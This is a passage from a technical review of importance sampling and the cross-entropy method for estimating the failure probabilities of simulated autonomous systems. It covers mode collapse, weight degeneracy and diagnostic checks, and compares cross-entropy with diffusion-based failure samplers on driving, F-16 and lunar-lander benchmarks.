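| Mean 4.2 at the critical step, ordinary pushes elsewhere | 0.59 | 3 |
| Closest reused Gaussian to q* (mean 0.17, standard deviation 1.28) | 0.0014 | 9 |
| Reused Gaussian after 16 unweighted rounds (mean 1.6, standard deviation 1.9) | 0.10 | 65 |
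| Mean 4 at every step | 0.50 | 195 |

The second row is the best compromise by the method's own criterion, and it produces one fall in about 700 runs. With ρ = 0.1, the weighted method would not reach even that rate. Its fit averages over all 25 steps, but only one step matters, so each round barely strengthens the critical push. The threshold stalls at about 1.4, far short of 4. Unweighted refitting continues to make progress, but only by making every push stronger and more variable. By the time a tenth of the runs fail, the falls are 65 nats less likely than true falls, and nearly all of that difference comes from pushes that did not contribute to the fall.

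A proposal with a separate mean for each step would learn much the same distribution for all 25 steps, because the critical moment comes at a random time. It would solve the problem if that moment always came at the same time. Extra samples don't help either kind of proposal, because neither can make the push depend on the state.

Something similar seems to happen in a simulated F-16 fighter with an automatic system for avoiding the ground. The system rolls the wings level and then pulls up, and the disturbances are errors in its measurements. Delecki and colleagues found that their state-dependent proposal increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the pull-up, which delayed the manoeuvre. The average disturbance under the cross-entropy method was small, and they infer that its proposal had to be wide to include the same failures. They saw a milder difference at a simulated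 pedestrian crossing, where the state-dependent proposal slowed the pedestrian down in front of the car and the cross-entropy proposal scattered the pedestrian's movements more widely.

In their paper on rare-event estimation, Corso and colleagues suggest that many of the failures found by a wide proposal have small weights, while Delecki and colleagues suggest that a wide proposal leads to large weights. Both can be true, because most of the failures contain needlessly strong disturbances and so have very small weights, while the occasional failure with mild disturbances has a comparatively large weight.

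### More than one way to fall

Suppose the robot can fall to either side, failing if the 25 pushes add up to at least 20 or at most −20. The failure probability doubles to 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The method's behavior now depends on how it fits its single Gaussian.

With weights and a full covariance matrix, the Gaussian stays centred on zero and widens to reach both sides, as it did for a single push. The standard deviation of the sum rises from 5 to about 21. About 34% of runs end in a fall, but many of these falls are far more violent than necessary. On average, the falls are 13 nats less likely than true ones.

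A Gaussian with independent steps cannot represent a tendency for pushes to go in the same direction, so the method can only increase the variance of every push. With large batches, weights and ρ = 0.1, the threshold then stalls at about 8.8 and the method never reaches a fall.

When elite runs count equally, chance breaks the deadlock. Suppose the variance stays at 1 and each round has 1,000 runs, of which the 100 with sums farthest from zero are elite. The average sum of those 100 will typically differ from zero by about 1, say to the right. In the next round, the proposal produces more runs that lean to the right, so more of them become elite and the imbalance grows about fourfold. By the third round, about 99% of the elite runs lean to the right. Researchers call this *mode collapse*, where a mode is one distinct way of failing.

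Larger batches barely delay it. A hundred times as many runs would make the first imbalance ten times smaller, but the imbalance grows fourfold each round, so it would make up the difference in a round or two. Once the proposal has settled on falls to the right, with a mean push of 0.85, it produces a fall to the left about once in 10¹⁶ runs, so no practical batch would contain one to correct the fit.

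The failures tend to be unlikely when the proposal spreads across the gap between the modes. Mode collapse alone doesn't make them unlikely. If the proposal collapses onto falls to the right, every fall it samples may be typical, and the average log-likelihood would look normal even though half of the true falls are missing. A tester therefore needs to check how much of the true variety of failures the sample includes, as well as how likely each failure is.

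Simulated systems show both problems. Delecki and colleagues trained a cross-entropy proposal on an inverted pendulum, which can fall to the left or right, and the proposal pushed it in only one direction. In an aircraft collision test, the cross-entropy proposal sampled more intruders approaching from below, while the state-dependent proposal sampled approaches from above and below equally. Corso and colleagues attribute the method's errors on their own pendulum to the same two causes, a missed mode or an overly wide proposal.

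A mixture of two Gaussians can represent two modes, but the fitting procedure may not find both. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) gave the cross-entropy method a two-part mixture and still found it prone to mode collapse on several systems with two modes. If the elite runs of an early round come mostly from one mode, both parts of the mixture can converge on it. Corso and colleagues tested a version with several proposals that is meant to prevent this. It assigns each sample to the proposal most likely to have produced it, and updates each proposal only with its own samples. This makes the proposals more likely to specialise, but the method still needs samples from every mode.

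The weights cannot be relied on to show that a mode is missing. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the neglected failures would have the largest weights, so a batch without them can have reassuringly even weights.

### Uneven weights in long runs

Weights counteract the drift towards unlikely failures, but in long runs they also introduce error. As the number of random inputs grows, a single weight can dominate the total. Beh, Shadmi and Simatos (2023), in *Insight from the Kullback–Leibler divergence into adaptive importance sampling schemes*, define this problem, weight degeneracy, as the largest weight's share of the total approaching 1.

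A rough calculation for the robot shows how this happens. If the proposal has a mean mₜ at step t and a variance of 1, the logarithm of a run's weight is

ln w(τ) = ½ Σ mₜ² − Σ mₜxₜ

Suppose the correct mean is the same at every step, but the tester estimates it separately for each step from n equally weighted elite runs. Each estimate then has an error with variance of about 1/n. Over T steps, these errors add about T/n to the variance of the log-weights.

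With 100 elite runs, the added variance is 0.25 for 25 steps, which does little harm, but 10 for 1,000 steps. If the log-weights follow a bell curve with variance v, the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted runs that would give an equally precise estimate) is about e^(−v) times the actual number. At v = 10 that factor is about 1/22,000, so 100 elite runs give an estimate no more precise than a single run would.

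If one run carries nearly all the weight, the next round's failures become less likely, because the new proposal uses that run's pushes as its means. Most of those pushes were random and had nothing to do with the fall, but the proposal now repeats all of them and adds fresh random variation. The average squared push roughly doubles, which lowers the log-likelihood by about half a nat per step, or 500 nats over 1,000 steps. The weights in the following round are even more uneven.

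This can begin with fairly few inputs. In *Improved Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, Chan and Kroese tried two sizes of the yes-or-no problem on which Kroese and colleagues tested the method. With 50 variables, the method took four rounds of 10,000 samples, and most of its learned probabilities lay between 0.56 and 0.66, close to the best value of about 0.6. The variance of the resulting estimate was about 20% larger than when they fitted the proposal to 10,000 samples from q*. With 80 variables, the variance was more than 100 times larger. The family of proposals was the same in both comparisons and contained a good proposal, so the weighted refitting caused the problem.

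Unlike in the earlier cases, more samples help here. So does a larger elite fraction, though Chan and Kroese warn that the computation required may become impractical. How quickly it grows is less clear. In *How to Deal with the Curse of Dimensionality of Likelihood Ratios*, Rubinstein and Glynn (2009) summarised the prevailing advice as avoiding importance sampling in high-dimensional problems, and offered a screening method as a partial remedy. Beh and colleagues reached a more optimistic result. They proved that the number of samples needed for learning can grow as a power of the number of inputs instead of exponentially, provided that the failure probability doesn't shrink towards zero as inputs are added.

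Counting the parameters first helps a tester choose a large enough batch. De Boer and colleagues suggest 5 to 10 runs per parameter for some optimisation problems, where all elite runs count equally. A weighted fit needs more, because when the weights are uneven, fewer runs have much influence on the fit.

### Small costs at every step

A proposal can match the true failures closely at each step and still produce very unlikely runs, because log-likelihoods add up over a run. Suppose the disturbances at most steps don't affect the failure, but the proposal draws them with a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1. Each one then lowers the run's average log-likelihood by (1.44 − 1)/2 = 0.22 nats, which would be hard to notice in any single disturbance.

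| Number of disturbances | Loss of log-likelihood (nats) | Ordinary spread (nats) | Increase in runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2 times |
| 200 | 44 | 10 | 370 times |
| 1,200 | 264 | 24 | about 10¹⁵ times |

The last row is the size of the F-16 problem, which has six measurement errors at each of 200 steps, or 1,200 disturbances. The ordinary spread is the standard deviation of the log-likelihood when the disturbances are nominal. It grows with the square root of the number of disturbances, while the loss grows in proportion to that number. With 25 disturbances, the log-likelihood of a run from the proposal is within the ordinary range, but with 1,200 it is more than ten standard deviations below the nominal mean.

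The final column shows why drawing more samples helps little. Beh and colleagues cite a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that importance sampling needs on the order of e^D samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target distribution to the proposal. If the disturbances are independent, D is the sum of their individual contributions. A disturbance that is 20% too strong adds about 0.03 to D, but 1,200 of them add 35, and e³⁵ is about 10¹⁵.

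The same accumulation occurs without Gaussian pushes. Yang and colleagues describe it for language models, where each token, or piece of text, contributes one ratio to the weight. They add that a proposal may reach the rare event through sequences that are very unlikely under the original model, while undersampling those through which the original model would usually reach it.

The total also depends on how much of a run the tester counts. A failure that takes 200 steps will usually have a lower log-likelihood than one that takes 25, even if every disturbance in both is ordinary. Dividing by the run's length makes the figures easier to compare, but it hides how small amounts add up. A total of 264 nats over 1,200 disturbances averages to the same 0.22 per disturbance, which looks harmless. Comparing whole runs with true failures of the same length avoids both problems.

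## How unlikely failures distort the estimated probability

A batch of unlikely failures can in principle still give a correct estimate of μ, because each run's weight corrects for the tester's changes to that run. With a batch of practical size, the estimate's accuracy depends on how much the weights of the failing runs vary.

### Small weights and uneven weights

Since μ is the failure rate r times the average weight of the failing runs, that average drops as r rises. For the robot with 25 pushes, the weighted proposal (mean push 0.85) produces falls with an average weight of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵. After five unweighted rounds (mean push 1.75), almost every run ends in a fall, so the average weight must drop to μ, which is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

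Small weights don't distort the estimate if they are equal. On the two-step beam every fall had a weight of 0.0004, so a single fall gave the average weight, and the tester only had to estimate r. When the weights differ, the estimate can be distorted because the average can depend on a few heavily weighted runs that the batch may not contain.

For the robot, the weight depends only on the sum S of the pushes. If the proposal has a mean push of m and leaves the variance at 1, then

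w = e^(12.5m² − mS)

Each extra unit of the sum S divides the weight by e^m. Under the weighted proposal, the average fall has a sum of about 24, and a fall with a sum of 20 has about 30 times the weight of one with a sum of 24. Under the five-round proposal, the average fall has a sum of 44, and a fall with a sum of 20 has about 10¹⁸ times its weight.

### Splitting the variance

Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into a part that depends only on how often runs fail and a part that depends on which failures they are. The derivation is short. The variance of one term in the estimate is its average square minus μ². Among the failing runs, the weights have mean μ/r. Let χ² be their variance divided by the square of that mean, so that their average square is (μ/r)²(1 + χ²). Only a share r of the runs fail and the rest contribute zero, so the average square over all runs is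 μ²(1 + χ²)/r. Subtracting μ² and dividing by the number of runs N gives

Var(μ̂) = (μ²/N) · [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ]

The term (1 − r)/r comes from runs that do not fail. On the beam, where χ² is zero and r is 0.25, it equals 3, which is why 300 crossings gave a 10% error. The term χ²/r comes from sampling failures in the wrong proportions. χ² is also the chi-square divergence, which measures how far the distribution of failures under the proposal is from the failure distribution q*. It is zero only if the proposal produces the different kinds of failure in the same proportions as ordinary operation does.

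The table applies the formula to the robot with 1,000 runs. The relative error is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by μ.

| Proposal | Failure rate r | (1 − r)/r | χ²/r | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 0.00003 | 31,600 | 0 | 560% |
| Weighted, with limit at γ | 0.59 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 7% |
| Unweighted, with limit at γ | 0.91 | 0.1 | 10.7 | 10% |
| Weighted, no limit | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 3,000 | 170% |
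| Unweighted, no limit | above 0.99999 | 0.000001 | 311,000 | 1,760% |

Nearly every run from the last proposal ends in failure, yet it needs about ten times as many runs as plain Monte Carlo for the same error. Once the failure rate r has reached 0.59, raising it to 1 can lower the bracket by at most 0.7, while χ²/r can grow without limit. Refitting the proposal to raise an already high failure rate can therefore reduce the error only slightly, but can increase it greatly.

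The table also shows that some distortion is tolerable. The unweighted proposal with a limit produces falls that are 7 nats less likely than true falls, which is about twice the ordinary spread among true falls, but its error is only 10%.

### Why a typical batch gives too low an estimate

A standard deviation of 1,760% of μ has to come from a few very large overestimates, because no estimate can be below zero and so none can be more than 100% too low. Since the estimator is unbiased, most of the other estimates must be too low.

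About 83% of the robot's failure probability lies at sums between 20 and 22. The sums under the five-round proposal average 44 with a standard deviation of 5, so about one run in 190,000 lands in that range. In a batch of 1,000 runs, the lowest sum is usually about 28, so the typical estimate is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, more than 700 times too low.

About one batch in 190 includes a run with a sum between 20 and 22. That run has a weight between 0.9 and 30, which alone makes the estimate 28 to 950 times too high. About 97% of batches give an estimate that is too low, but the rare high estimates offset them, so the average over endless repetitions is still μ.

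Plain Monte Carlo also usually underestimates μ. In 97% of batches of 1,000 ordinary runs, the robot never falls and the estimate is zero. But a tester who sees no falls knows that the batch contains almost no information about μ. With the five-round proposal, the tester sees 1,000 falls and gets a definite estimate that is hundreds of times too low.

*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) studies rare-event estimates for sums of independent random inputs, like the robot's pushes. In its analysis, the number of samples grows as the event gets rarer, but not necessarily fast enough for the estimate to settle. If the proposal is badly chosen and there are too few samples, either no sample reaches the event or the estimate approaches the probability of a smaller event inside it. For the robot, a typical batch from the five-round proposal estimates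 roughly the probability that the pushes add up to 27 or more, which is 3 × 10⁻⁸.

The number of runs needed is again about e^D, where D is the divergence from q* to the proposal. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that with far fewer runs the estimate will probably be well below μ. For the weighted proposal e^D is about 4, for plain Monte Carlo it is 1/μ, or about 32,000, and for the five-round proposal it is about 130,000. (These figures indicate when an estimate starts to be of the right size. A 10% error takes many more runs.)

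The cross-entropy method is derived to minimise this same D, which is the right quantity. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest that people who choose proposals by their variance should minimise D instead, because the variance often implies a far larger sample than good performance requires. The robot's estimates are bad because its refitting leaves out the weights and the limit, and so no longer minimises D.

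### Missing one way of falling

Suppose the robot can fall to either side, but the proposal, again with a mean push of 0.85, has collapsed onto falls to the right. Its 1,000 runs then estimate only the probability of a fall to the right, with an error of about 7%. Practically every batch therefore gives about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, half the true probability of a fall to either side.

Owen shows the cross-entropy method doing this with two independent Gaussian inputs, where the event occurs if either exceeds 6. Over ten rounds of 1,000 samples, the proposal moves towards large values of one input, and the method underestimates the probability by about half. When the event requires both inputs to exceed 6, the method does well because there is only one region to find.

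The estimator for the two-sided robot is still unbiased, but this has no practical value. A fall to the left occurs about once in 10¹⁶ runs and has a weight of more than 10¹¹. A batch of 1,000 runs that included one would give an estimated probability of more than 100 million. These falls make the theoretical standard deviation about 3 million times μ, but in practice the estimates stay close to half of μ.

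The theoretical variance is therefore a poor measure of the typical error. Suppose that the robot falls to the left only if the pushes add up to −30 or less. Those falls then make up 0.003% of the failure probability, so missing them barely changes the estimate. The typical error drops from 50% to 7%, but the theoretical standard deviation drops only to about 1.5 million times μ. Choi and Glynn discuss a similar event with one common side and one much rarer side. Plain Monte Carlo can have a lower variance than a proposal aimed at the common side, yet that proposal often performs better in practice. They conclude that the better estimator depends on the number of runs available and the accuracy required.

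The e^D rule is also unreliable here. For the symmetrical robot, it gives about 10⁸ runs, but a tester would need about 10¹⁶ to see a fall to the left. The theorem is precise only if the log-weights of true failures lie close to their average. Here they form two clusters about 36 nats apart, one for falls to each side, and the average lies between them, far from both.

### Proposals that are too narrow

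A proposal can also cause trouble by varying too little. Suppose a robot receives one push, drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and falls if the push is 3 or more. The variance of the estimate depends on the average of w², which under the proposal is the integral of p²/q over the failing pushes. If the proposal is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then for strong pushes p²/q behaves like

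e^(−x² + x²/(2σ²))

If σ² is less than 1/2, the exponent is positive and the expression grows without limit as x increases, so the integral and the variance are infinite. The University of British Columbia lecture notes *Monte Carlo methods* give the same boundary of half the nominal variance, and show that above it the variance of the weights is finite but grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

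The cross-entropy method can easily cross this boundary, even with perfect fitting. Most pushes that topple this robot are only slightly stronger than 3, so the variance among them is about 0.07, and the best-fitting Gaussian has the same variance. For the robot with 25 pushes, fitting a separate variance for each push avoids the problem because each variance hardly changes. A full covariance matrix fits the failures better, but it reduces the variance of the sum to about 5% of its nominal value, so the probability estimate has infinite variance.

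The effect on the estimate depends on how much of the failure probability μ lies in the tail that the proposal rarely samples. In 1,000 runs, the narrow proposal for a single push seldom produces a push above about 4.1, and stronger pushes account for only about 1% of μ. The typical estimate is therefore only about 1% too low, even though its variance is infinite. The five-round proposal for the 25 pushes gives an estimate with finite variance, but that estimate is typically wrong by a factor of more than 700.

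Narrow proposals are more dangerous when ordinary disturbances include occasional extreme values. Owen warns against using a Gaussian proposal when the nominal distribution is a Student's t, because the t distribution's tails shrink much more slowly. A wider Gaussian has the same problem, since its tails still eventually become negligible beside those of the t. Using a t proposal for Gaussian disturbances is safe.

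Owen also describes the defensive mixture, a general protection against huge weights that Hesterberg proposed in 1995. The tester draws a share α of the runs from the nominal distribution and the rest from the learned proposal, then computes every weight against the mixture of the two. No weight can then exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1, the rare overestimates become much smaller, and the standard deviation for the two-sided robot drops from about 3 million times μ to about 9 times μ. But the typical estimate is still half the true value, because only about one batch in 300 contains a fall to the left among its 100 nominal runs.

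### What the weights cannot show

Testers usually judge an estimate by the weights in the batch. The most common summary is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

According to *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), the effective sample size ranges from 1, when a single run has all the weight, to the number of runs, when all weights are equal. Owen adds that the formula treats the weights as fixed numbers unrelated to the outcomes, although both depend on the same run.

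When the aim is to estimate μ, the sums in the effective sample size should include only the failing runs. Including the whole batch can make the value misleadingly high or low. A thousand ordinary runs with no falls have equal weights and an effective sample size of 1,000, but they provide almost no information about μ. The weighted proposal for the robot typically has a whole-batch value of about 5, because it rarely produces the mild pushes of ordinary safe runs, but its 590 or so falls have an effective sample size of about 180.

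The effective sample size often does reveal a bad proposal. Owen estimates the chance that a ten-task software project, which takes about 18 days on average, will take more than 70. Lengthening every task fourfold gave an effective sample size of 4.9 from 10,000 runs, with 43% of the weight on one run. Lengthening only the four tasks whose delay holds up the whole project gave an effective sample size of about 7,500 from 200,000 runs, and an estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of about 1%. The robot's five-round proposal would also fail this test, since its effective sample size is usually between 1 and 3.

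The usual error bar is less informative. If a tester computes the relative error from the batch itself, the result is

√(1/ESS − 1/N)

with the sums again over the failing runs. Since the effective sample size is never below 1, this can never exceed 100%. For the five-round proposal the true figure is 1,760%, so every batch understates it by a factor of more than 17. *Advances in Importance Sampling* notes that estimating the variance is usually a harder problem than the original one, and Chatterjee and Diaconis call the variance computed from the sample inherently unreliable as a test of whether the estimate has settled.

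More seriously, all these quantities depend only on failures that the proposal has produced. For the two-sided robot with a one-sided proposal, a batch typically has an effective sample size of about 180 and an estimated error of 7%. Both figures are correct only for falls to the right. The true χ² is about 5 × 10¹⁵, but the tester would compute about 2.

Yang and colleagues show this with a small discrete example, in which the proposal samples mostly from one side of the failure region and rarely from the other. They draw many batches and compute χ² from each. Most batches contain no samples from the second side, so most of the computed values are far below the true one. The underestimate is largest when the proposal covers the failures most poorly, because the runs that contribute most to χ² are then the least likely to be drawn.

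The reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, also measured in this example, averages over the sampled failures instead of the true ones. Its estimates cluster close to the true value because the failures that contribute most are also the ones the proposal produces most often. It is still a poor test for missing failures, because it rises by only ln 2, or 0.69, when the robot's proposal ignores half of all true falls. Computing it also requires μ, and a tester who used the batch's estimate of μ, which is half the true value, would miss even that small increase.

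The largest weights give a somewhat better warning. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) shows that when the weights have infinite variance, estimates can still jump after 100,000 draws. The variance computed from any batch is finite, but it keeps growing as the batch gets larger. The remedy is to fit a standard heavy-tailed curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the largest weights. Its shape parameter k measures how slowly the tail shrinks, and values above 0.5 indicate infinite variance. *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2019) reports 0.7 as the practical upper limit for k, and warns that proposals with finite variance can behave just like ones with infinite variance at realistic sample sizes. The robot's five-round proposal is an example, because none of its falls can have a weight above 30, but in a batch of 1,000 the largest weights differ so much that k would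 be well above 0.7. The one-sided proposal would pass this check, since k also depends only on the falls in the batch.

The same problem can affect how testers combine estimates from several rounds. The textbook rule weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its variance. Owen warns that this is unsafe when the variances are computed from the samples, because they tend to rise and fall with the estimates. A round that misses the failures with the largest importance weights has both a low estimate and a low computed variance, so the rule gives it the most weight. He recommends weighting round k in proportion to √k instead. This ignores the computed variances and relies on later proposals being better.

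### Checks that use other evidence

Drawing several batches from the drifted proposal will reveal the problem. Estimates from batches of 1,000 runs often differ by a factor of ten or more, and the typical estimate rises with batch size. With 10,000 runs it is about 10⁻⁶, some 24 times higher than with 1,000 but still about 30 times too low. A steady rise like this suggests that the failures with the largest weights are still missing from the batches.

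New batches from a one-sided proposal will agree closely, so the tester also needs to repeat the learning, preferably from different starting points. Comparing the estimates still isn't enough, because repetitions that settle on falls to the left give about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and so do those that settle on falls to the right. The tester should therefore also check which way the robot falls in the failures found. If each repetition is equally likely to settle on either side, five repetitions will all settle on the same side about 6% of the time. Starting some with pushes to the left and others with pushes to the right makes this less likely.

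How a tester summarises the error across repeated estimates also matters. Under mean squared error, an estimator that always returns zero has a relative error of 100%, lower than plain Monte Carlo's 560% for the robot. Yang and colleagues note that an underestimate can add at most 1 to the relative squared error, while an estimate 100 times too high adds 9,801. They instead measure how many powers of ten separate each estimate from μ, and report the value that 95% of repetitions stay within. An estimate of zero then has infinite error. This measure suits safety testing better, but it requires a trustworthy value of μ for comparison.

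Uesato and colleagues could estimate the failure probability independently because their agents failed often enough for a very long plain Monte Carlo run, with 20 million episodes for the humanoid and 5 million for a driving agent. They then repeated the shorter estimates many times and counted how many were wrong by more than a factor of three. They argue that the good results also show that their method samples all the important failures, since neglecting some would make the variance very large. The comparison with the independent estimate is stronger evidence, because if some failures never appear in the repetitions, the variance they cause won't appear there either.

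For agents that fail too rarely for this, Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain Monte Carlo alongside importance sampling. If plain Monte Carlo finds at least several failures, the tester uses its estimate. Otherwise, the tester uses the importance-sampling estimate. This requires at most twice as much testing as plain Monte Carlo alone. It protects against bad estimates for agents that fail fairly often, but for a very reliable agent, the tester uses the importance-sampling estimate without a check.

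A tester can still check such an agent at an easier threshold. The robot's pushes add up to 11.6 or more in 1% of ordinary runs, so 10,000 ordinary runs are enough to measure that probability to within about 10%. The weighted runs used to estimate μ can estimate this probability too, by counting every run with a sum of at least 11.6. With 1,000 runs, the weighted proposal estimates it to within about 12%. The five-round proposal gives about 4 × 10⁻⁸ again, which is obviously far from 1%, because all its runs exceed both thresholds.

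This check also exposes the problem with the one-sided proposal. In ordinary operation, the pushes add up to at least 12.9 in one direction or the other about 1% of the time. Half of those runs lean to the left, so the one-sided proposal would give an estimate of 0.5%. The tester could also see from the ordinary runs which direction is missing.

The threshold shouldn't be so easy that a good proposal fails the check or that near misses have little to do with real failures. If every run counts, the average weight should be 1, but for the robot's weighted proposal, which is good, it is typically about a quarter because that proposal rarely produces ordinary safe runs. If a robot falls to the left only because a joint locks under an extreme load, milder pushes to the left may look completely safe, and the two estimates can agree at every threshold Monte Carlo can reach.

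## How closely the failures match those of ordinary operation

For the simple robots, the failure distribution q* follows from a formula. For a realistic simulator, testers have to approximate it by running the system under nominal conditions until it has failed about a thousand times. They can then compare this reference set with the failures a proposal produces. One such set took two billion runs, so these comparisons are scarce. Nearly all come from one group at Stanford University, and most use the cross-entropy method as the baseline for a newer technique, which the researchers may have tuned more carefully.

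### Density and coverage

Most of these studies use two scores that Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) designed for judging image generators, in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*. To compute them, a tester draws a sphere around each reference failure, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. Where true failures are common, the spheres are small and crowded together. With N reference failures and M sampled ones, the scores are

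density = (1/(kM)) · Σ (number of spheres that contain sampled failure j)

coverage = (number of spheres that contain at least one sampled failure) / N

Density measures how typical the sampled failures are. A perfect sampler scores 1 on average, and a sampler that concentrates on the most crowded regions can score more than 1.

Coverage measures how much of the true variety of failures the sample includes. The sample misses a reference failure only if its k nearest neighbours, counting both sets together, all belong to the reference set. If the sets are equally large, a perfect sampler misses each reference failure with a probability of about 1/2ᵏ, so even a perfect sampler has a coverage of about 0.97 when k = 5.

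For the robot that can fall to either side, a proposal that produces only typical falls to the right would have a density of about 1 and a coverage of about 0.5. Coverage is less sensitive to wrong proportions. If 20% of 1,000 sampled falls were to the left, instead of the correct 50%, coverage would still be about 0.90.

Density and coverage both have known weaknesses. In a test with two identical Gaussian distributions, *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) reports large errors in density with 10,000 samples or fewer, and the studies below use about 1,000. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that density is also unreliable when the number of samples is very large. Small differences in density therefore mean little. The 2023 paper also describes a case where coverage stayed at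 1 while the variety of the samples changed a great deal, so low coverage is stronger evidence of a mismatch than high coverage is of a match.

The scores are also limited for safety testing because the driving and diffusion studies below compute them from the paths that the vehicles or robots take, not from the disturbances. A needless disturbance that barely changes the path hardly affects either score, although it can make the run far less likely under the nominal distribution.

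### Collisions at an intersection

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* compares the cross-entropy method with a diffusion model at a simulated four-way intersection. The car under test arrives from the south, and a second car arrives from any of the four branches. Both cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a fixed rule that computes a car's acceleration from the traffic ahead. The disturbances are errors in the second car's measured position and velocity, given by four numbers at each of 23 steps. A run fails if the cars collide. Plain Monte Carlo took three weeks and about 770 million runs to collect between 1,017 and 1,892 failures for each branch.

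| Second car from | Failure probability μ | Sampler | Failure rate r | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | Cross-entropy | 1.30% | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| North | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | Diffusion | 0.48% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| East | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ | Cross-entropy | 1.38% | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| East | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ | Diffusion | 1.60% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| West | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | Cross-entropy | 0.69% | 0.77 | 0.24 |
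| West | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | Diffusion | 0.94% | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| South | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Cross-entropy | 0% | – | – |
| South | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Diffusion | 21.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 |

In the north, samples from the cross-entropy method fail almost three times as often as those from the diffusion model, but the failures are less typical and leave out about half of the reference set. They include too many collisions of one rare kind and too few of two other kinds, so a tester who looked only at the failure rate would choose the worse sample.

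In the east and west, the cross-entropy method does worse on all three measures. In the east, its sample contains many collisions of two kinds that hardly ever occur in ordinary operation. In the west, it largely misses two kinds that are prominent in the reference set. One would expect both patterns from a single Gaussian that has to represent several separate modes.

The method still helps considerably in these two cases. In the west, it raises the share of failing runs from one in 46,000 to one in 145. But the diffusion model raises it further and represents the true failures better. Computing time doesn't explain the difference, since both samplers took between 31 and 33 hours for each of these branches. The comparison in the north is less even, because the diffusion model trained for 90 hours and the cross-entropy method for only 32.

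The cross-entropy method finds no collisions in the south, its hardest case. The true failures there are widely scattered, with no obvious cluster to fit a Gaussian to. Yet the diffusion model has its highest failure rate in the south, so a failure that is very rare in ordinary operation isn't necessarily hard to produce.

The diffusion model also has gaps, and in the west it leaves out more than half of the reference set. In the follow-up study, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, the researchers first tried to train one model for all four branches. Failures from the north soon dominated the training data and the model missed the other branches, so the researchers trained a separate model for each.

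The same study compresses each diffusion model, which removes noise in 1,000 steps, into a faster one that needs a single step. On the northern branch, this raised the failure rate from 0.48% to 2.32%, but lowered density from 0.96 to 0.64 and coverage from 0.90 to 0.20. The study suggests that the faster model may concentrate on a smaller set of the most likely failures, which would explain the lower coverage, but density should then have risen. On the other three branches, the faster model also had a higher failure rate and lower coverage, though the differences were smaller.

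Across the three samplers tested in the north, coverage falls from 0.90 to 0.48 to 0.20 as the failure rate rises, so the trade-off between failure rate and realism is not peculiar to the cross-entropy method. But low density or coverage does not always come with more failures. In the east and west, the cross-entropy method produces fewer failures, and they are also less realistic.

### Diffusion sampling with a moving threshold

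The intersection study builds on Delecki and colleagues' diffusion-based failure sampler, which borrows the moving threshold of the cross-entropy method. A diffusion model generates a sample by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Here the sample is a full sequence of disturbances, and the model also receives a target robustness, which is how close to failure the run should come.

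Training starts with a batch of ordinary runs. In each later round, the model generates disturbances for a range of targets between the current threshold and actual failure, and the simulator measures how close each run came to failure. The threshold moves to the level that the best half of the batch reached (the best 30% for the F-16), but never beyond the failure threshold itself. The model then trains on every run that meets the current threshold, including runs from earlier rounds. Training stops once the threshold reaches failure.

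This method is close to the unweighted cross-entropy loop but uses a far more flexible family of distributions. The training has no importance weights, so the model is not guaranteed to converge to the failure distribution q*. But training stops as soon as the threshold reaches failure, which avoids the repeated refitting that caused most of the distortion in the robot example.

The targets also let the model move toward failure faster than the threshold alone would allow. On the lunar lander, the budget was ten batches of 10,000 runs. Halving the target's probability ten times reduces it by a factor of about 1,000, but reaching the lander's failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ takes about 21 halvings. The model has to make up the difference by generating runs closer to failure than most of those in its training data. In a two-dimensional test problem, removing the targets increased the number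 of rounds from four to eight and slightly lowered density, coverage and the failure rate.

Delecki and colleagues tested the sampler on that problem and four simulated systems:

| System | Disturbances per run | Failure probability μ | Reference runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 million |
| Driving at an intersection | 96 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 million |
| Lunar lander | 400 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 billion |
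| F-16 ground avoidance | 1,200 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 million |

The lander fails if it touches down outside the landing pad, and the disturbances are errors in its measured horizontal position and orientation. The F-16 starts in a dive at 600 feet, and the disturbances are errors in its measured orientation and rotation. Each reference set contained 1,000 failures. Every method had the same number of simulator runs, and the researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

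The diffusion sampler had higher density and coverage than the cross-entropy method on all five problems. More than 66% of the runs it sampled ended in failure on both the lander and the F-16. On the pendulum and the lander, the cross-entropy method's coverage was below 0.5, even though it used a mixture of two Gaussians. Delecki and colleagues report that the diffusion sampler's advantage was largest on problems with many disturbances and rare failures. They attribute its high failure rates to its flexibility. Here too, matching the true failures more closely didn't require a lower failure rate.

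### Typical failures that leave out most of the variety

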